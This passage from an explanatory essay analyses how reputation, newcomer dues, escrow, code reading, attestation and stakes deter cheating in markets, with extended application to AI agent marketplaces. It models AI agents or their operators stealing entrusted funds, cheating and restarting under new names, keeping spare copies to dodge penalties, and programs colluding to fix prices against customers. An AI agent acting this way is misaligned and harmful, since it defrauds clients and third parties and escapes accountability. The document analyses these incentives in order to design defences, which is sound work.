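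The proof rests on two ideas. The first is the comparison made earlier, that veterans must do enough better than newcomers to make cheating and returning unprofitable. The second is that a large community can't avoid this by treating newcomers badly only after a round in which somebody cheated. That could work in a small group, but in a large one somebody slips in nearly every round, so a player who cheats and returns under a new name is treated much as newcomers would have been anyway. In a group of 10,000 where each player slips once in 1,000 rounds, only about one round in 22,000 passes without a mistake, so newcomers would almost always be treated badly.

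The other idea is that dues that go to veterans create the necessary gap with the least total loss. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the veteran gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, so the gap between them grows by 3 while their combined payoff falls by only 1. If two newcomers cheat each other, the pair loses 2 and each falls only 1 behind the veterans. Schemes that start newcomers on small deals also waste value, because the veterans gain nothing from them.

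Veterans who cheat by accident also have to start again, because if the group excused them, other players would cheat on purpose and claim it was an accident. Friedman and Resnick find that a community can avoid the loss by charging entry fees or by using identifiers that each person can obtain only once.

### What people do when they can start again

The theorem describes players who have settled on the best strategy, but real buyers may demand too little or too much from newcomers. Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested this with 288 students in Bonn. In each 20-round session, six people played buyers and six played sellers, with a new partner every round. Both partners started the round with 10 units of money. The buyer could send any part of this to the seller, the experimenter tripled it, and the seller decided how much to send back. The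 buyer then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad. Half of the participants started in round 1 and the rest joined in rounds 4, 8 and 13, so a seller labelled "new" might really be new.

Wibral ran eight sessions under each of three conditions. In the first, sellers kept their ratings throughout. In the second, they could erase their ratings for free before any round and reappear as new players. In the third, there were no ratings.

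| | Permanent ratings | Erasable ratings | No ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount the buyer sent, out of 10 | 7.04 | 6.00 | 5.16 |
| Buyer's average return | 61% | 36% | 16% |

On both measures, the option to erase ratings removed slightly more than half of the improvement that permanent ratings had brought. But each condition had only eight sessions. If erasing made no difference, a gap at least this large between permanent and erasable ratings would still appear about 9% of the time for the amount sent and 6% of the time for the return. The evidence that erasable ratings are better than none is even weaker.

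When sellers could erase their ratings, 90% of those who appeared new after the first round were old sellers who had wiped their records. Buyers lost 10% on average when they dealt with these sellers and made 40% with real newcomers. Buyers couldn't tell the two groups apart, so they sent sellers who appeared new only 4.88, compared with 7.38 when ratings were permanent. Real newcomers received a third less trust because other sellers had erased their records.

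Even so, buyers were too generous to new sellers for dues to work as they do in the model. A seller with one more bad rating than good ones received 3.29 on average, and erasing the record to appear new raised that to 4.88. Sellers seem to have understood this. They erased their ratings in 28% of the rounds where they could, and 63% of those erasures came when they had exactly one more bad rating than good. When ratings could be erased, sellers who collected more bad ratings than good earned 20.74 per round, while those who collected more good than bad earned 18.39. When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned about the same. Buyers earned 12.33 per round with erasable ratings, down from 14.49 with permanent ones, while sellers' average income hardly changed.

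Buyers would have earned more by sending "new" sellers nothing, which would also have ended the profit from erasing. Wibral suggests that they may have felt this was inappropriate. Many sellers were also more honest than the players in the model. In the final round, when a good rating no longer had any value, 11 of the 34 sellers who received money gave the buyer a return of at least 50%.

The result also held in a simpler game, in which buyers chose whether to buy and sellers chose whether to ship. Wibral ran it with 48 people under each of two conditions. Buyers who met a new seller bought 96% of the time when sellers could not erase their histories, but only 52% of the time when sellers could.

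These experiments had a fixed last round, unlike the model, so they do not directly test the model's formula. But they suggest that a community can fail to demand high enough dues even when its members are suspicious of newcomers, because each buyer who gives a newcomer a chance makes renaming a little more profitable.

Newcomers are at a disadvantage in real markets too. For *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues worked with a vintage postcard dealer who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. Over twelve weeks he sold 198 matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his established name and the other to one of seven new names. He gave the same service under every name, but used a different listing style for each new one so that buyers would not notice the connection.

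The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more, although the margin of error is wide, from about −1% to 19%. Some of that premium may come from customers who remembered the dealer, since his previous buyers made 24% of the bids under his established name and 11% under the new ones.

On a typical lot, which sold for $14.99, the premium comes to $1.23. If a seller took $15 for a lot, kept the cards and started again under a new name, he would have to sell about twelve lots at the newcomer's price before the discount cancelled his gain. The discount could quite possibly last that long, since the new names' disadvantage did not measurably shrink while they collected up to 17 positive ratings. But Resnick and colleagues could not establish whether the premium was large enough to deter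 cheating, partly because they did not know how much a seller could make by cheating before his reputation collapsed.

Resnick and colleagues also tested whether a bad rating hurts a new seller. They bought from some of the new names and gave three of them one or two negative ratings each. The dealer then offered 35 more matched pairs of lots. Under the names with negative ratings, 14 lots sold, compared with 16 under the names without. Neither this gap nor the difference in prices was statistically significant. The sample was small, and the researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never opened the detailed feedback. If that is right, a new seller who cheated once would have had no need to change names, because few buyers would have noticed.

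### Agents, copies and operators

We can reasonably assume that AI agents will be able to get new names for free. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based market of autonomous agents, would let an agent create its own identifier when it starts running and begin trading immediately. Others would then decide how far to trust it based on the reputation it builds through recorded transactions. In such a market, suspicion of unknown agents in effect makes newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation.

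Short lives are less of a problem for agents that make many deals, because the model measures turnover per meeting, not per day. An agent that runs for an hour and makes 600 deals under one name has an α of about 1/600, so the average loss from dues would be less than 0.1%. But an agent started for a single purchase has an α of 1, so neither dues nor permanent names can deter it from cheating. Permanent names can keep agents honest only if they average at least two deals each, and dues require a considerably higher average.

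Single-purchase agents are also a problem when they are honest. With α = 0.1 across the market, an honest newcomer loses about 0.05 on average in its first meeting, so entering the market for one deal isn't worthwhile. An operator with many such agents would do better to have them all trade under one lasting name, so that each new agent benefits from the record of those before it.

An operator may outlive its agents, and *Tempting the Agent* allows for this by letting either the agent or the entity controlling it decide whether to abandon a reputation. In a market where α is 0.1 and q is at its minimum, an operator who never leaves averages 0.95 per deal if it cheats every time and changes names after each deal. If it keeps one name and trades honestly, it averages 1.06 once it has paid its dues, because it occasionally collects dues from others. The two strategies tie for an ordinary player,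 who expects to leave after ten rounds. Dues should therefore work better on operators than on the players in the model, provided that operators control what their agents do.

An operator can undo this advantage by running copies side by side. In the model each player has one meeting per round, so an offender who starts again pays dues in a meeting where a veteran would have earned about 1.06. Most of the penalty is this missed profit. But suppose an operator has enough regular work for ten agents. It can run an eleventh copy that pays dues under a spare name, then switch to that name when one of the ten cheats. This interrupts no regular work, so the operator gains 1 from the cheating and loses only the 0.05 that a newcomer expects to lose, plus the cost of running the copy. If the operator had enough work for all eleven, the trick would fail, because losing any of the names would mean losing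 trade.

In one respect, a large operator may be easier to deter than the players in the model. The theorem assumes that one player's decision can't be distinguished from everyone else's mistakes. But if an operator controlled a tenth of the agents in a market and made them all cheat at once, the total amount of cheating would visibly jump. The community could demand heavier dues from newcomers after such a jump and lighter dues at other times. Nobody has shown that this would work, and a software fault in every copy of a popular model would trigger the same punishment.

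The model also assumes that everyone sees a breach before the next round begins. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online shop with language models as buyers and sellers, where experimenters can delay the ratings. Even a short delay would stop dues from deterring cheating if newcomers paid them only at their first meeting. If a breach stays hidden for one extra round, an offender can cheat twice under the old name before leaving. With α = 0.1 and dues in every round, cheating twice gains about 1.8, more than the roughly 1.5 lost by starting again. Newcomers would have to pay dues for longer, which would make the market less attractive to honest ones.

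Finally, dues deter only those who mind them. Friedman and Resnick mention fraternity initiations, where newcomers do chores or put up with humiliation. Humiliation wouldn't bother an AI agent's operator, and a program can do chores with little effort. But the operator would lose money paid as dues whether or not the agent cares. Suppose that bad treatment hurts a particular operator only a fraction λ as much as it hurts an ordinary player, while the gain from cheating is the same. With α = 0.1, dues in every round then deter cheating only if 1.71λ ≥ 1, so an operator who feels less than about 58% of the usual loss will cheat however often veterans demand dues. Harsher dues would deter more of these operators, but they would also drive away honest newcomers who feel the whole loss. Friedman and Resnick similarly conclude that when players have unequal payoffs, the best available dues would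 keep some people out and still leave others cheating regularly.

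## Whether cooperation can hold without lasting names

The communities described so far keep track of conduct by name, but cooperation may be possible without that. Strangers can punish a breach without knowing who committed it, partners can make anyone who leaves worse off, programs can read each other's code, and a third party can hold the payment until the work is done. Each method works under some conditions, but each needs something to last, even if it isn't the cheat's name.

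### Punishing whoever comes next

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members know only what happened in their own dealings. In the strategy, which Pei (2023) describes in the course notes *Lecture 16*, each player cooperates until someone defects in one of his meetings, and from then on he defects against everyone. Defection therefore spreads from victim to victim until it reaches the player who started it.

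Take a group of four, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, whom chance sorts into pairs each round, with the usual payoffs. Ana cheats Ben in round 1 and gets 2. In round 2 she meets Ben again with probability 1/3. Both defect, she gets 0, and nothing else changes. Otherwise she cheats Carla or Dev for another 2, while Ben cheats the fourth player. After that all four defect and Ana gets nothing more. If W is what she can expect from round 2 onwards, then

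W = (1/3)δW + (2/3) × 2, so W = 4/(3 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, cheating yields a total of 2 + 0.9 × 1.90 ≈ 3.7, while honesty yields 10. Honesty is the better choice whenever δ is at least 0.69, up from 0.5 when the same two players always met.

The threat is empty unless Ben is willing to carry it out. Cooperating in round 2 would lower his payoff for that round by 1, whoever he met. The only benefit would be keeping Carla or Dev trusting a little longer, which is worth at most 0.6 to him, so he defects.

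Cooperation in larger groups requires more patient players. In a group of 1,000, Ana could expect to cheat between eight and nine more people before the collapse reached her. The threshold for δ rises to about 0.93, so players with δ = 0.9 would now cheat.

Victims may also be less willing to punish. Suppose that cheating an honest partner earns only 1.2 and that players are very patient. In a large group, Ben's next partner is almost certainly still honest, so Ben loses 0.2 by holding back for one round. Three players will then be defecting instead of four, and because the number roughly doubles each round, this delays the collapse by about 0.4 rounds. During that delay Ben can collect 1.2 a round from people who still cooperate, so he gains about 0.5 by holding back. This is more than he loses, so he won't punish, and Ana has much less to fear. Pei explains that Kandori's proof avoids this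 problem by making the loss from cooperating with a defector very large, and that this loss has to become implausibly large as the group grows.

A single mistake also sets off the same collapse as deliberate cheating. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) added an amnesty. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and on some draws they all go back to cooperating. Amnesties make victims more willing to punish, because slowing a collapse is less valuable if it may soon end anyway. In the group of four with δ = 0.9, cooperation can hold with an amnesty after 24% of rounds, so a collapse lasts about four rounds on average. Ellison found that cooperation with amnesties survives small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient.

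Like the earlier schemes for punishing everyone, however, it fails in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round and each amnesty ends almost as soon as it begins. Friedman and Resnick point out in a footnote that the theoretical result depends on the order of the limits. If the rate of mistakes goes to zero first and the group grows afterward, the average payoff can approach 1. If the group grows first while the rate of mistakes stays fixed, the best possible average payoff approaches 0, as Friedman showed in separate work. They consider the second order more realistic for online communities, where they expect at least one mistake per round. In that limit, even names that people can drop at will are much better than none. Permanent names allow a payoff of 1, and free names with dues for newcomers still allow about 0.95 when a tenth of the players leave each round.

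Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that anonymous cooperation fails in large groups if some members always cheat and their number is uncertain enough, however patient the rest are. If there are n habitual cheats and one ordinary member starts imitating them, the group behaves exactly as it would with n + 1. The others can't reliably tell the difference, so they can't reliably punish the imitator. With an expected 100 habitual cheats in a very large group, one more changes the probability of any given pattern of behaviour by at most about 4 percentage points.

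An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), considers two remedies. Splitting into smaller groups can restore cooperation, but members forgo some trade. Making identities observable doesn't help much once the group is very large relative to its members' patience. This suggests that recognising a partner is of little use at that scale without information about how the partner treated others. Consistent with this, Kandori also found that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or licence, that the community updates systematically.

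Contagion also works poorly between buyers and sellers. In Pei's example, a buyer who has received bad work from one seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next, who is probably honest. A more elaborate scheme by Deb and González-Díaz can overcome this among very patient players. It includes a long scheduled period in which every seller does bad work and buyers continue to trust them. Cooperation is therefore possible in principle, but a marketplace seems unlikely to adopt such a rule.

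*Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) tested in the laboratory whether anonymous strangers would cooperate over an indefinite number of rounds. Full cooperation was a possible equilibrium in every condition. People could sustain cooperation even when anonymous, and some ways of monitoring and punishing others raised it significantly. But the subjects mostly punished selectively, whereas contagion requires victims to punish whoever they meet next. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small anonymous groups can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they do so by contagion.

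### Making it expensive to leave

Two partners can enforce cooperation between themselves, without a community, if neither can easily replace the other. Friedman and Resnick compare easily replaced pseudonyms with models by Ghosh and Ray (1996), Kranton (1996) and Watson (1999), in which either partner can leave at any time and find a new one who knows nothing of the past. Cooperation then requires that a partner lose something by starting over. The partners can arrange this by trading for low stakes at first.

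Suppose a market stays open for another round with probability 0.9, and anyone who leaves a partner finds another at once. At full stakes, an honest trader earns 1 a round and a cheat earns 2. If new partners trade at full stakes, staying honest is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 on average, while cheating and leaving is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 even if the cheat is honest from then on, so everyone would cheat.

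Now let every new pair spend two rounds trading at 40% of full stakes. A new partnership is worth

0.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.86.

Cheating at full stakes and leaving yields 2 + 0.9 × 8.86 = 9.97, slightly less than the 10 from staying. Cheating during the trial is also worse than behaving well. In the first round, it yields 0.8 + 0.9 × 8.86 = 8.77, compared with 8.86 for behaving well. Like dues, the trial makes a newcomer's position worth less than an established partner's.

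Honest players each lose 1.14 when they enter a new partnership, even if their last partner cheated them. A trader with a good public reputation keeps it when a partner cheats and disappears, but a victim in these models has to start again at low stakes with someone new.

New partners are also tempted to skip the trial. Any two would do better by trading at full stakes immediately, as long as everyone else's trials still deterred them from leaving. If every pair did this, partners would lose nothing by leaving. Schneider and Taudien (2024), in *Credit and Anonymity*, find a similar problem in a model of loans to pseudonymous accounts. When a lender and borrower agree on the largest loan that the borrower would still repay, they ignore the effect on other loans. If every pair does this, a good reputation loses its value and lending collapses. To prevent this, lenders have to lend less than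 their own borrowers would repay. In Watson's model, pairs have their own reason to start small, because some partners are less trustworthy than others and a small start limits what is at stake while they find out.

Slow starts require each partner to recognise the other from one deal to the next. A private key that only the two of them use would be enough. But the method can't help an agent that makes one purchase and shuts down. Like dues, it is also weaker against an operator that keeps spare copies ready. Schneider and Taudien's borrowers gain nothing from a second account because finding a lender takes time they could spend using the first.

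### Reading the other party's code

A partner's history would matter less if one could read its decision rule directly. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Two lines are enough:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

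If both players submit this program, both get 1. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 0. So neither has a reason to change programs, even though they may never meet again and know nothing about each other's past.

The rule is brittle, since one extra space in an otherwise identical program leads to defection. A program could instead run the other one to see what it would do, but two programs that begin this way would never finish. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. With ε = 0.01, a program that always defects earns only 0.02 on average against it, compared with 1 for one that cooperates.

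Language models are much harder to read than these programs. A model consists of billions of numbers, and its behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory and the documents it receives. A partner could simulate it only with access to all of these. Two agents that run the same model under different instructions are not the same program in Tennenholtz's sense.

The partner also needs to know that the code it inspected is the code that is running. Hardware attestation can help. A secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs it with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of a known model. If the chip is sound and its key has not leaked, the signature proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software. Unlike a check on behaviour, this could expose a secretly swapped model before it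 does harm.

Attestation doesn't prove that the software will behave well. If the fingerprint leaves out the instructions, the operator may have told an otherwise honest model to cheat. Even if the fingerprint includes them, the operator can give the agent false documents, or show a partner one attested copy while another does something harmful elsewhere.

The partner still needs tests of that software or a record of its behavior to predict its conduct. The record can be attached to the fingerprint instead of an account, which makes a good reputation harder to steal because different software will not produce the same fingerprint. A bad reputation is no harder to escape, however, since changing a single weight in the model gives it a new fingerprint, and buyers would have to treat the result as a newcomer.

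### Holding the payment until the work is done

Escrow makes cheating unprofitable within a single deal, so it doesn't depend on the parties' future dealings. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026), a draft standard, describes a version for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A client creates a job and names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline. Once the client and provider agree on a price, the client pays it into a contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the money. The provider then submits the work. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it.

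Under escrow, a translation agent that delivers filler would earn nothing if the evaluator is competent and honest, even if the agent planned to shut down a minute later. Escrow can therefore deter single-job agents that names and dues cannot. It also gives the provider some protection, because the client can't withdraw the money on its own once it is in the contract.

But both sides have to trust the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and their standard provides no way to appeal. It also allows the client to act as evaluator, so a client could reject a good translation, recover the money and still keep the translation. An evaluator who secretly works for the provider could approve filler.

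An evaluator can also harm the provider by doing nothing, because after the deadline anyone can trigger a full refund to the client, even if the provider submitted the work on time. Some versions let the client attach a program, called a hook, to the job. A faulty or malicious hook can block approval until the deadline passes, with the same result. Operators may restrict clients to audited hooks.

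The evaluator's pay can also bias its decision. In the sample code that accompanies the standard, the evaluator receives a percentage of the price if it approves the work and nothing if it rejects it. Suppose the fee is 2% and a job costs $20, so an honest approval earns the evaluator $0.40. A provider with worthless work could offer a $10 bribe and still keep $9.60. The evaluator would refuse only if accepting put at least 25 such fees at risk, or if it had some other reason to be honest.

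An evaluator that handles thousands of jobs could easily have that much to lose, if clients can recognise it and learn of its misconduct. Escrow therefore reduces the number of parties that need a reputation. A market might work with thousands of sellers under disposable names and a few dozen evaluators under lasting ones. But if evaluators can change names as easily as sellers, they can escape a bad reputation in the same way.

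Developers have begun to work on the problem of disposable identities. In the Ethereum Magicians forum's thread on *ERC-8183*, one participant describes a design that makes disposable evaluators expensive by requiring a waiting period and a minimum stake, a deposit that a bad evaluator can lose. The design also assigns evaluators partly at random so that clients cannot choose a friendly one. Another post in the thread reports an evaluator running on a test network that charges a fixed fee per evaluation and requires no stake for now. World Chain, a blockchain that verifies whether its users are human, announced in March 2026 that it was adopting ERC-8183. According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, jobs can then restrict the client and evaluator roles to verified humans.

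Some jobs need no human or AI judge. If a client hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another, a contract can check that the agent has deposited the right amount before releasing payment. No comparable test exists for the quality of a translation. CryptoSlate, a news site, lists secure hardware and cryptographic proofs among possible ways to support an evaluator's judgement, but says none is yet a settled standard for commerce between agents.

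Crapis and colleagues propose using escrow alongside reputation. They recommend recording the outcome of each job in ERC-8004, the register of agents' identities and ratings.

### Norms outside the contract

The four methods require different things of the people and programs that use them.

| Method | What it requires | What still has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Contagion | A small group, patient members and few mistakes | Membership of the group |
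| Starting small | Repeated dealings and a real cost of replacing a partner | Each partner's means of recognising the other |
| Reading code | Code that a partner can understand, and proof that it is running | A link between the software and what others know about it |
| Escrow | A price, a deadline and a result that someone can judge | The evaluator's identity, unless a program can do the checking |

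Many norms don't meet the last set of requirements. An agent may ask other agents pointless questions or abandon a negotiation without telling anyone. Each instance does too little harm to justify a deposit and an evaluator's fee, but a market full of such agents would be unpleasant to use.

Honesty in open-ended talk is harder still to put in a contract. Suppose one agent asks another which of three suppliers is the most reliable. The answer may mislead without containing a false sentence, and the harm may appear months later, after any escrow has paid out. Attestation could show which model gave the advice, but not whether the advice was honest. A community with names and a shared record could at least compare many such answers over time. Fudenberg and Wolitzky, in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement*, find that when information is noisy, community enforcement favours low-stakes relationships,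 and they connect this to networks for advice and job recommendations. So reputation may be especially useful for some of the norms that escrow does not cover.

None of the four methods requires restraint toward third parties unless someone adds it to the rules. If a client hires an agent to copy a competitor's private data, the agent may deliver what the client ordered and an evaluator may approve it. Two programs that read each other's code may cooperate perfectly in fixing prices against their customers. Contagion helps the victim only if the victim also trades with the group, and a slow start protects only the two partners. The defence contractor in the earlier router story had no deal with any of the agents that entered its network, so it had no payment to withhold or partnership to end. It also could not ask others to shun the culprit until it knew who that was.

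## When abandoning or selling a good reputation pays

In the trading games described so far, a cheat gains 1 whatever its reputation. In practice, clients entrust more money to agents with better records. A travel-booking agent might book one train ticket for its first client and, after a thousand good ratings, hold the travel budgets of several companies. It now earns more in fees, so it has more to lose by cheating, but it could also steal far more at once.

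*Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models an agent that in each period either works honestly for a fee or takes some of the money in its care and continues from a worse position, often under a new name. People in cryptocurrency markets call such a theft a rug pull.

The model gives an agent's reputation a level, F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity, M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1. The volume of business v that clients entrust to the agent rises with each, and an improvement in ratings raises v more when the record is longer. The paper's numerical examples use v = √(F × M), so an agent with perfect ratings (F = 1) but a short record (M = 0.04) gets only a fifth of the business it would get with a full record (M = 1).

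### Temptation in a single period

The choice depends on five other quantities. The values below are for illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| f | Fee, as a share of v | 0.05 |
| θ | Share of v that the agent could steal | 0.5 |
| κR | Cost of starting again after a theft | $10 |
| κS | Stake, as a share of v | 0 to 0.46 |
| a | What it costs the agent to tie up each dollar of stake for one period | $0.02 |

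An honest agent earns fv in fees, less aκSv because it can't use its stake for anything else. A thief takes θv, forfeits the stake κSv and pays κR to start again. Theft therefore brings in more than honest work in that period when

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)] × v > κR.

Without a stake, the bracketed term equals 0.45, so theft becomes profitable once clients entrust the agent with about $22. A stake of 30% raises that threshold to about $64. At a stake of about 46%, the term falls to zero and theft is unprofitable at any volume.

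| Stake (κS) | Honest income when v = $100 | Thief's income when v = $100 | Temptation begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | $40 | $22 |
| 0.3 | $4.40 | $10 | $64 |
| 0.46 | $4.08 | −$6 | Never |

These figures leave out the cost of doing the work well, which only an honest agent bears, so temptation begins somewhat earlier than they indicate.

The stake has to grow with the agent's business. A fixed deposit of $30 would deter theft up to a volume of about $88, but a month later the same agent might be handling $200. If a marketplace capped every agent at $200, a stake of 41% would be enough.

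The model also assumes that a thief always forfeits its stake. If clients could prove only half of all thefts, the required stake would rise from 46% to about 94% of v. Stakes are therefore a weak defence against misconduct that is hard to prove, such as a translation slightly worse than the client paid for.

### Counting the future

The one-period condition ignores the fees that an honest agent can expect later. These are easiest to add in the paper's limiting case, where reputation changes so slowly that one can treat it as fixed while the agent stays honest. If each period is still weighted δ times as much as the previous one, honest work without a stake is worth fv/(1 − δ) in total.

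Suppose clients entrust an established agent with $100 a period and a newcomer with $10. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, staying honest is worth $25. Stealing brings in $40 after the cost of restarting, plus about $2 from later honest work as a newcomer, so the agent steals. If δ is 0.95, staying honest is worth $100 and stealing about $50, so the agent stays honest.

As an agent's reputation grows, each extra dollar of volume adds θ to what it could steal today and f/(1 − δ) to the honest fees it can expect. A better reputation makes the agent safer only if the second amount is larger. In the example, the two are equal at δ = 0.9. An agent with δ = 0.95 has less reason to steal as its reputation grows, while one with δ = 0.8 has more and will steal once its volume passes $32. Clients who give the largest jobs to the best-rated agents may therefore be giving them to the agents most tempted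 to steal.

How clients treat newcomers matters as much as how patient agents are. If δ stayed at 0.95 but clients entrusted every newcomer with $27 instead of $10, an agent could steal $13.50 in every period, pay $10 for a new name and keep $3.50, while an honest newcomer would earn only $1.35. Even the established agent with $100 in its care would do slightly better by stealing that and then repeatedly stealing under new names. A higher entry fee or more caution toward newcomers would remove this option.

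Future fees also reduce the stake that a marketplace needs. At δ = 0.8, with newcomers back at $10, a stake of 28% is enough to deter theft at any volume, compared with 46% in the one-period calculation. But the marketplace can't see δ, and an operator that plans to quit tomorrow has no future fees to lose, so only the 46% stake would stop it from stealing today.

*Tempting the Agent* also solves the full model numerically, without assuming that reputation stays fixed, and measures how much of the range of possible ratings and record lengths would lead an agent to steal. This share generally shrinks as stakes rise and as agents put more weight on the future. In one set of results with δ = 0.9 and very slow updating, temptation rises with reputation when there is no stake, and a large enough stake eliminates theft. When each new rating counts for more, the simple thresholds become less accurate,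 and a better reputation can raise temptation in one part of the range while lowering it in another.

None of the paper's numbers come from a real market. In its baseline, an agent can steal 70% of the volume and charge a 6% fee, and a market with a different θ or δ could give the opposite result. The model does show that a high rating does not always mean the agent would lose more by stealing than it would gain.

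### Keeping a damaged name

An agent that steals might not need a new name afterward. Suppose its rating F and record length M are both 0.9, and each period's feedback makes up a tenth of its rating. If it steals and receives the worst possible feedback, its rating falls to 0.81, while its record gets slightly longer. By the formula v = √(F × M), its volume of business drops from 0.90 to 0.86, a loss of about 5%. Under a new name, with F and M both at 0.01, the paper's values for a newcomer, it would lose 99%.

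*Tempting the Agent* accordingly finds that agents generally steal in fewer situations when a theft forces them to restart than when they can keep the damaged name. This result differs from the earlier argument, in which fresh starts protect offenders, because clients behave differently. In the paper's example, they distrust newcomers almost completely and forgive a known thief almost completely, so a thief does better under the old name.

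To deter theft, a marketplace has to make both the thief's old name and a new one unattractive to use. If it averages a theft into the same score as late deliveries, a long run of good ratings hides the theft and the old name stays attractive. The marketplace could instead display a proven theft separately, or close the account and force the thief to start again as a newcomer.

### What stakes cost honest agents

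In the example, a 46% stake cuts an honest agent's income by 18%, from $5.00 to $4.08 per $100. The cut depends on what else the agent could do with the money. Stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a steady value, could earn interest if the agent lent them out, so locking them up means losing that interest. A stake that pays interest costs the agent less.

If a were $0.10 instead of $0.02, the stake needed to remove one-period temptation would be 50%, and tying it up would cost the agent its entire fee. The paper assumes that a is smaller than f, which rules out such cases. Beyond that limit, according to the paper, a very high stake could defeat its purpose by making honest work unprofitable.

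Even within the limit, raising the stake can make theft relatively more attractive to agents with a lot of business. A thief loses the stake once, while an honest agent pays to tie it up in every period, at a total cost of a/(1 − δ) per dollar. The effect can occur when that total exceeds one dollar. In the limiting case, though, a higher stake never makes an otherwise honest agent steal.

Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. Agents put effort into their work to earn better ratings and win more business. A stake makes each extra dollar of business less profitable, so they have less reason to make that effort. By the same result in the paper, agents put in less effort as their rating rises, because there is less new business left to win, and more as their record matures, because clients then respond more strongly to the rating. For all these reasons, a marketplace does best with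 the smallest stake that still deters theft.

### Selling the name

An owner about to leave the market has no future fees to lose but may be able to sell its name. In Kreps's model, described earlier, the resale price keeps each short-lived seller honest only as long as everyone expects the name to stay valuable.

In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) modeled a market in which sellers differ in quality, a firm's name is its only asset, and clients cannot see when a name changes hands. He proved that sellers in such a market will always trade names, even if everyone knows when the market will end. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (2002), he let some sellers choose how hard to work, and showed that owners close to retirement have as much reason to make an effort as young ones because they can expect to sell the name.

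Suppose half the sellers are good and succeed in 80% of jobs, while the other half are opportunists who work just hard enough to succeed in 40%. Each seller works for two periods. Sellers who fail drop their names and take new ones for free, while retiring sellers who succeeded sell their names to newcomers. If good and opportunistic newcomers are equally likely to buy, 58% of successful names belong to good sellers, compared with 38% of new names.

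Clients pay in advance, and they know that opportunists will make no effort in the market's final period. If a successful job is worth 1, clients will therefore pay 0.47 to a seller with a successful name and 0.30 to one with a new name. A successful name is worth the difference, about 0.17. A young seller who succeeds keeps the name and earns 0.17 more in the next period, while a retiring seller who succeeds sells it for 0.17. Both gain the same amount from success, so both work equally hard.

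A successful name cannot become worthless just because people stop believing in it. If successful names had no value, opportunists would stop making an effort, and most successes would come from good sellers. Clients would then pay more for a successful name, which would make it valuable again.

Tadelis concludes that a market for names cannot sort good owners from bad. If clients believed that only good sellers held successful names, they would pay a high price for work done under one. An opportunist would then be willing to pay more for such a name than a good seller would, because the opportunist has poorer prospects without it.

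Trade also makes names less informative. If nobody could sell a name, 67% of successful names in the example would belong to good sellers instead of 58%, because untested newcomers could not buy one. A successful name would be worth 0.19 to a young seller, slightly more than with trade, but nothing to a retiring one. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) describes a similar trade-off: high-quality owners can sell their names when they retire but expect lower returns from them while they work.

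Economists disagree about whether trade in names helps overall. Filipovich (2000) studied several economies with a finite number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers, and found that trade in names never improved what people got from trading and sometimes made things worse. The benefit that Tadelis found therefore depends on details of the market and may not appear in a new one.

### An agent account with a new controller

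An operator can sell an AI agent's account by handing over the secret key, and clients would not notice. Under the ERC-8004 standard, the agent's identity is a token that its holder can transfer. Tadelis's argument seems to fit this case well, since the seller has a reason to protect the ratings until the sale. But the bad owners in his argument only work less hard, while the new controller of an agent account might empty it.

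Suppose the operator in the earlier example, whose clients entrust it with $100 a period and which has posted no stake, plans to retire. On its last day, it can steal $50, or it can earn $5 honestly and then sell the account. It will stay honest only if the account sells for more than $45.

If δ = 0.8, an honest buyer would pay at most $25, since that is all the account will ever earn. A thief who intends to steal $50 and disappear might pay up to $50. The prospect of selling to the thief for perhaps $48 would keep the retiring operator honest, but the thief would still steal from the operator's clients one period later.

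At δ = 0.95 the market works much as Tadelis hoped. An honest buyer will pay up to $100 for the account and outbids the thief, so the retiring operator has good reason to protect its ratings. The prospect of a sale therefore protects clients only when honest work under the name is worth more than what someone could steal with it.

Marketplaces could instead tell clients whenever an account changes hands. Tadelis found that this disclosure can make society worse off, and he warned in an earlier version of his paper, *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, that the market for names can collapse. It would collapse in this example if clients treated a sold account as a new one. Nobody would pay more than about $10 for the account, even at δ = 0.95, so the retiring operator would gain more by stealing the $50 than by selling.

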